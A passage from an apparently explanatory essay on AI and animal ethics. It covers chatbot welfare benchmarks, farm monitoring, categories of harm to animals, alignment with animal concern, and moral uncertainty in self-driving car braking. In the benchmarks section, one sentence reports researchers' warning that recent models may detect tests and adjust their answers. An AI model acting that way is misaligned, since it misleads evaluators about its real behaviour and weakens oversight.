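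The same writers asked GPT-5.1, then a recent OpenAI model, for the ten most pressing ethical issues in the world. Animal welfare or cruelty appeared in six of ten answers, but never among the first three issues listed. With only ten answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The article gives no earlier figure for this question, so only the poisoning example shows a change over time. Whether six out of ten is too low depends on how important animal welfare is compared with war or poverty, which the test cannot determine.

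The chatbots' help with cooking changed much less. They would still provide recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs. A model may therefore mention the suffering of fish when asked about ethics but not when asked how to cook trout, even though cooking requests probably affect more fish.

Some tests come closer to this by checking for answers that could lead to harm. Kanepajs and others tested models this way in 2025, using some questions from the discussion site Reddit, according to Jotautaitė and colleagues. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* lists two tools, the Animal Harm Benchmark and CompassionBench, that advocates can use to compare companies' models. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that recent models may detect when they are being tested and adjust their answers, so any of these tests may make a model look better than it is.

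SpeciesismBench and the rescue dilemmas are also limited to animals. A model could get a perfect score on both and still give no weight to a wetland or a rare plant. A sentientist would accept that, but an ecocentrist would not.

### Farms without farmers

Many AI systems that affect animals do not answer questions. Nautilus describes systems that monitor farmed animals for signs of disease or injury. These can shorten an animal's illness by bringing treatment or slaughter sooner. But they also allow a company to keep more animals in the same shed, because an outbreak is less likely to spread unnoticed. Some suppliers advertise the higher stocking density as an advantage. A hen made miserable by crowding can still lay eggs, so a system that measures only lost production will not detect her suffering.

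Automation may also remove the farm workers who occasionally report cruelty to animal welfare organisations. The United Kingdom's *Animal Welfare Act* makes it an offence for "a person" to fail to take reasonable steps to meet the needs of an animal for which that person is responsible. A farm run by machines would still have an owner, and owning an animal brings responsibility for it, so the concern raised in Nautilus that nobody would be responsible seems too pessimistic. Proving the offence would be harder, though. A camera that follows every hen could record more suffering than a worker saw, but this would help only if engineers programme the system to look for suffering and the company lets outsiders see the recordings.

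## How should AI designers decide which beings to consider?

A camera in a hen house is used to monitor hens for suffering only if someone has decided that it should be. To make such decisions well, designers need to know which beings their system will affect, then decide which of them matter for their own sake and how the design should account for their interests.

### Five kinds of harm

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, give designers a way to find the animals that a system affects. They distinguish five kinds of harm, adapting a classification by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser:

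1. Intentional harm that is illegal or widely condemned. People have tried to hack into conservationists' tracking data in order to hunt or trade animals, including Bengal tigers in India.
2. Intentional harm that is legal or widely accepted. Some ecologists are developing traps that recognise feral animals and spray them with poison.
3. Unintentional direct harm. Nesting ravens in Canberra attacked delivery drones, apparently because they took them for a threat to their young, and the trial came to a halt.
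4. Unintentional indirect harm. Tourists' selfies with tigers have reportedly spread through social media and encouraged businesses that keep the animals cruelly.
5. Foregone benefits, where people could use AI to help animals but don't. Volvo has a system that uses radar and machine learning to detect large animals, according to Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, while vehicles still miss many small ones. If engineers could protect hedgehogs at a reasonable cost and do not try, the hedgehogs lose a benefit.

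Some of these cases involve little or no AI, but they suggest what people would do with better tools. They also show that a designer's good intentions do not determine where a system belongs on the list. In 2015 the government of Western Australia ordered the killing of a great white shark, a protected species, near a beach. Officials knew it was there only because scientists had tagged it for conservation research, and the scientists said there was no evidence that it had threatened anyone. The government thought the order was justified, while Coghlan and Parker discuss it among the illegal or illegitimate uses. Either way, designers of tracking systems should ask who else will want the data.

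Livestock monitoring can cause several kinds of harm at once. A company that uses it to crowd more animals into a shed harms them intentionally but legally. Other harms are accidental. If the software gives pigs the wrong dose of medicine and nobody can tell how it calculated the dose, the farmer may discover the mistake only when the pigs fall ill. Farmers who rarely enter the shed may lose the ability to tell what is wrong with an animal, and animals that rarely see people may panic when someone comes in. Coghlan and Parker add that researchers mostly haven't yet established how accurately such systems measure welfare on real farms.

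The philosopher Leonie Bossert suggested giving AI's benefits to animals as much attention as its harms. Coghlan and Parker (2024), in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, welcome the suggestion but defend starting with harms. They argue that a software company may have no special duty to improve animals' lives but normally has a strong duty not to make them worse. Regulators also increasingly ask companies to assess risks, so a list of harms is easy to use.

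If the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit, it matters whether we classify a case as a harm or a missed benefit. Suppose a self-driving car kills exactly as many hedgehogs as a human driver would. It seems better to call this a harm and ask whether the carmaker could reasonably have prevented it. The carmaker could say that the hedgehogs are no worse off than before and have only missed a benefit, but the car still crushes them, and a taxi company could not excuse running over pedestrians by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

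Computing also harms animals that never come near a sensor or a screen, because mines, power stations and discarded equipment damage their habitats. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and only part of this was for AI. A designer cannot tell from that figure alone how many animals suffered. A solar-powered data centre on a former car park may displace very few, while one that burns gas and draws cooling water from a wetland could affect thousands. Coghlan and Parker define harm as something that happens to individual animals, so an ecocentrist would have to list the wetland as a separate victim.

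### How much concern is enough?

A list of affected animals does not settle how much they count. Coghlan and Parker assume that animals matter for their own sake but deliberately leave open how much. That question has become a dispute about alignment, which means making an AI system act on the intended goals and values. Developers usually have human goals and values in mind. Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake, roughly as follows:

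1. People should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant cost.
2. AI systems that developers align without concern for animals pose significant risks to animals, now and in the long term.
3. Developers can give these systems a basic level of concern for animal welfare, and this would greatly reduce the harm.
4. Therefore, there are strong moral reasons to align AI systems with at least this basic level of concern.

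The argument requires only modest assumptions. Peter Singer, who co-wrote it, believes in equal consideration, but people can accept the first premise without sharing that belief, even if they hold the Greater Value Thesis.

When people can help an animal with almost no loss to themselves, nothing outweighs the animal's interests, however slight they are. This answers an attitude that Mary Midgley called relative dismissal. Coghlan and colleagues describe relative dismissers as people who grant that animals have some value but think that human concerns nearly always outweigh it, so that we may ignore animals in practice.

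Coghlan and Parker replied in 2026 that a basic level of concern is sometimes too little. A chatbot that suggests a recipe has a small and uncertain effect on any pig, but a program that controls the air, food and medicine in a pig shed determines almost everything that happens to the pigs inside. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Singer and his co-authors answered that they had emphasised "basic" concern for practical reasons, not as a matter of principle. They agreed that the right degree of concern depends on what the system does, and that developers should aim higher as this becomes feasible.

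The two sides are now close, but the condition about significant costs still needs clarifying. The worst harms to farmed animals are often the most profitable to continue. Giving each pig twice the space would cost a company a great deal, whereas programming a chatbot to mention animal welfare costs next to nothing and may not help any pig. If lost profit counts as a significant cost, basic alignment would change little in the pig shed. We would need to know whether a cost is significant compared with the harm it prevents. That depends on how much a pig's interests count, a question the first premise allowed people to avoid.

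### What a model learns from its raters

Developers train many language models partly on people's preferences. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model to give answers that this program scores highly.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap chicken recipe. One answer gives only the recipe, and another adds a sentence about how chickens raised for cheap meat live. If most raters prefer the shorter answer, the model will learn to leave the sentence out. This can happen even if the raters believe that chickens matter, because they may just want to start cooking. Chickens can't rate the answers, so nothing corrects the result.

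Human preferences include some concern for animals, which is presumably one reason models refuse to help with killing a dog but will often discuss killing a pig. Training on those preferences therefore protects an animal only to the extent that raters happen to care about it. Richard Routley objected to making the blue whale's survival depend on people's tastes, and the same objection applies here.

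A developer could ask raters to reflect before they choose, tell them how broiler chickens live, hire vets to do some of the rating, or write down principles for the model to follow. Each of these methods would probably change the model's answers, and someone has to choose among them. *Why current language models should align* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, points out that leaving animals out of alignment is a choice about values, not a technical necessity. That is true, but it does not show that developers are entitled to make the opposite choice on everyone's behalf.

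### Values that users do not share

Most users eat meat. If a few hundred people at an AI company think this is wrong, it is not obvious that they are entitled to build their view into a system that millions of people consult. *AI for One Welfare*, an article about software for assessing animals' welfare, cites evidence that ChatGPT can influence people's moral judgements even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who disagrees with a newspaper can buy another, but a user may never notice that a model has left out an option.

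Developers cannot rely only on what users agree about, since they already make models refuse requests that many users would like granted. If a majority wanted help cheating immigrants out of their wages, a developer could still refuse because the immigrants would suffer. A sentientist would say the same of pigs. But hardly anyone openly denies that immigrants matter for their own sake, while people sincerely disagree about how much pigs do. Developers who override that disagreement should at least be open about it.

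How much they override also depends on what they ask the model to do. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a forum post, arranges the possible aims from broad principles, such as compassion, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells or using genetic technology to abolish the suffering of wild animals. Most people already accept compassion, but they have not agreed to redesign wild animals, and a developer who was wrong about that could do enormous damage.

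It also matters whether the model leaves users free to decide. A model can inform a user who asks about eggs by explaining how caged hens live, but it manipulates her if it secretly drops eggs from every recipe. Information will not help the hens if she buys the same eggs as before, so a sentientist may find openness a poor substitute for protection. But stronger protection can come from legislation, which voters can contest and repeal. Developers can most easily justify applying convictions that most people already hold, such as that animals should not suffer for no good reason. The basic level of concern is therefore easier to defend than anything more ambitious, even if Coghlan and Parker are right that it is sometimes too little.

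### Asking animals and speaking for them

Once a designer has decided that an animal's interests count, she has to find out what they are. The animal's behaviour can reveal some of them. In 2017 Marina von Keyserlingk and colleagues trained dairy cows to push a weighted gate and kept adding weight. The cows pushed about as hard to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed. This is a reason for a farm's software to record whether a cow can go outside, as well as her health and milk yield.

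Results like this do not show what a good life is for a cow. Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that gives closely confined animals many pleasures and little pain but no chance to make choices or live as free animals do. The system serves these animals well if only pleasure and pain matter, but it deprives them if activities such as play and company are also good for an animal in themselves. A welfare score has to combine such things, and *AI for One Welfare* warns that software for assessing welfare may follow a particular ethical view without its users being told.

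Researchers in animal-computer interaction design technology with animals as well as for them. Their projects include sound systems to make life more interesting for zoo elephants, and devices that signal to detection dogs by touch. An animal can take part in the design by using a device, ignoring it or walking away. Animals sometimes also give feedback that researchers did not seek. Australian scientists had to abandon one study because the magpies helped one another remove their trackers.

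Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* discusses a more ambitious idea, that AI could extract animals' values from data and combine them into something a system can be aligned with. It says this offers few immediate solutions. Even if it worked, combining the values of cats and mice would require deciding how much each should count.

Another method is to appoint people to speak for animals, much as Scanlon's trustees would in moral theory. Australian committees that approve animal experiments must include someone with a demonstrated commitment to animal welfare. The Swiss canton of Zurich for years employed a lawyer to represent animals in criminal cases. In 2010 the lawyer, Antoine Goetschel, acted for a dead pike, arguing that an angler had made it suffer by taking about ten minutes to land it. The court acquitted the angler. That year, about 70 per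 cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer.

An AI company could borrow the idea by putting a vet or an animal behaviour specialist on the panel that approves a product. This representative would need the power to delay a release, or the company could ignore her. The company would still have to choose whom to appoint, because no representative would be neutral. For example, someone who speaks for cats and someone who speaks for songbirds would disagree about a robot that lets cats out at night.

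### Animals on the road

Designers still have much to learn about how animals interact with autonomous vehicles, drones and robots. Tran and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on the subject, and only nine reported research that directly investigated these interactions. They also watched 39 YouTube videos, read 11 Reddit discussions and interviewed eight experts. Their study shows what can go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because videos that people choose to post probably show unusual encounters.

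Many robotic lawnmowers do not detect hedgehogs, especially small ones, and injure them. In one survey of more than 200 dog owners, 61 per cent of the dogs reacted neutrally to their first delivery robot, but 8 per cent avoided it and 9 per cent were aggressive. Many of the dogs that disliked the robots did not get used to them. The main safety standard for personal care robots classifies an animal in the robot's path as a "safety-related object", the same category as a bollard.

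The experts recommended consulting vets and behaviour specialists at the start about how a system might affect animals. One engineer described using ordinary and thermal cameras to look for cassowaries, large flightless birds, and learning only later that they are not active at night. A biologist could have told the team this before it bought the cameras. Another expert pointed out that software makes trade-offs explicit, and imagined a button that would let people turn off a car's efforts to avoid animals. Human drivers decide in an instant whether to brake for a dog, and few could say what rule they follow, but a car company has to choose a rule in advance.

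### A dog in the road

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is on a quiet road when an animal steps out. The animal is too small to damage the car. If the car slows gently, the animal has a 90 per cent chance of being killed. If it brakes hard, that falls to 10 per cent, but the passenger's chance of dying rises by 1 in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.) Hard braking therefore saves 0.8 animals on average for every 0.00001 passengers it kills. If *w* is how bad the animal's death is compared with the passenger's, the car should brake hard when

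0.8 × *w* > 0.00001, which means when *w* is greater than 1/80,000.

Under a human-only rule, the animal's death is bad only because of what people lose by it. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars when judging safety measures. At that rate the extra risk costs about 130 dollars, so the car should brake if the animal's death would lose people more than about 160 dollars' worth of anything they value. The rule would protect a pet, because its family would lose far more than that. It would also protect a bird of an endangered species, since conservationists often spend thousands of dollars on a single one. It might not protect a stray, because people may lose nothing when it dies.

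The implications of the Greater Value Thesis depend on how much more humans count than animals. If any human interest outweighs any animal interest, the thesis leads to the same decisions as the human-only rule. If a passenger counts a thousand times as much as a dog, the car should brake even for the stray, because 1/1,000 is much larger than 1/80,000.

A German ethics code for automated driving is stricter than either. Tran and colleagues report that it requires systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to humans. Read literally, the code would forbid braking hard even for a family pet, because hard braking carries a small risk of injuring people, although its drafters may not have had such small risks in mind.

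A sentientist will brake for all three. A dog has fewer years to lose than the passenger and probably fewer plans, but even if its death is only a hundredth as bad as the passenger's, that is 800 times more than is needed to justify braking. The sentientist gives the bird no extra weight for being rare. One of the experts made the same point: "A species is not sentient in itself, only the individuals are."

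Rarity matters most to an ecocentrist. If only 200 of the birds are left, one death removes half a per cent of the species. Neither dog contributes much to a wild community, and the stray may be eating wild animals. A theory that values only the community could not justify braking for the dogs, but J. Baird Callicott's later theory could, because it also values individuals.

| View | Pet dog | Stray dog | Endangered bird |
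|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only rule | Brake hard | Slow gently | Brake hard |
| Greater Value Thesis, any human interest first | Brake hard | Slow gently | Brake hard |
| Greater Value Thesis, 1,000 to 1 | Brake hard | Brake hard | Brake hard |
| Sentientism | Brake hard | Brake hard | Brake hard |
| Ecocentrism, only the community counts | Slow gently | Slow gently | Brake hard |

All five views favour the bird, though for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Bryan Norton predicted. The views diverge if braking becomes riskier. If hard braking adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the passenger dies, *w* has to be greater than 1/800 to justify braking for the dogs. The sentientist still brakes for them, but someone who counts a passenger as worth a thousand dogs does not. If the sentientist thinks a bird's death is only a thousandth as bad as a person's, she will not brake for the bird,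 though an ecocentrist might.

Thinking about a whole fleet can also change people's minds. If its cars meet animals like this a million times, braking hard at the original risk would save about 800,000 animals and kill about ten passengers. Someone who was happy to brake for one dog may hesitate over the ten people. He should then ask whether he was ignoring the passenger before or is ignoring the dogs now, because the ratio of dogs saved to passengers killed has not changed.

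### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Suppose the car encounters a stray dog, and the car's designer is unsure which moral view is right. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that only humans count, 30 per cent that a human counts a thousand times as much as a dog, 10 per cent that sentientism is right, and 10 per cent that only communities count.

If she follows the view she finds most probable, the car slows gently and probably kills the dog. She would be ignoring a 40 per cent chance that she is doing something wrong, even though she could avoid it with very little sacrifice.

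William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a different approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They recommend treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts, at least when the theories can be compared. The designer multiplies the weight that each view gives the dog by the probability that the view is right, and adds up the results:

(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 1/1,000) + (0.1 × 1/100) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.0013, or about 1/770.

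This weight is roughly a hundred times what she needs to justify hard braking at the original risk. Even if she were 99 per cent sure that only humans count and gave sentientism the remaining 1 per cent, the dog's weight would be 1/10,000, and the car should still brake. At the higher risk of 1 in 1,000, however, the dog's weight of 1/770 is barely more than the 1/800 required, so a small change in her probabilities would reverse the answer.

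The calculation assumes that the different views share a scale. That is fairly reasonable here, since the passenger's death would be very bad on all of them, and the designer can measure the dog's death against it. It is less clear how to put the extinction of a species on the same scale.

The method also gives questionable results when it multiplies small probabilities by large numbers. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an insect's death is a millionth as bad as a person's. If a drive on a summer evening kills a thousand insects, the method treats this as equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a person, and the driver should perhaps stay at home. Some people will accept this. Others will think that a 1 per cent suspicion about insects should not decide whether people may make ordinary trips.

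Ord and Nick Bostrom have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over policies. The few delegates who speak for insects could not ban driving, but they might win something the others care less about. Sentientists might support protecting nesting sites in return for hard braking whenever no other car is close behind. Delegates who care only about people might insist that the car never swerve into oncoming traffic. But nobody knows how imaginary delegates would bargain, so a designer can easily imagine them reaching the result she wanted. She would do better to ask real passengers, vets and conservationists to negotiate, and publish the rule they agree on.

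Designers may well begin with the car's speed, because a car that slows down at dusk, when many animals are about, seldom has to choose between an animal and a passenger. Slowing down would protect people too, but one expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues warned that sparing animals would make deliveries slower and cost companies money.
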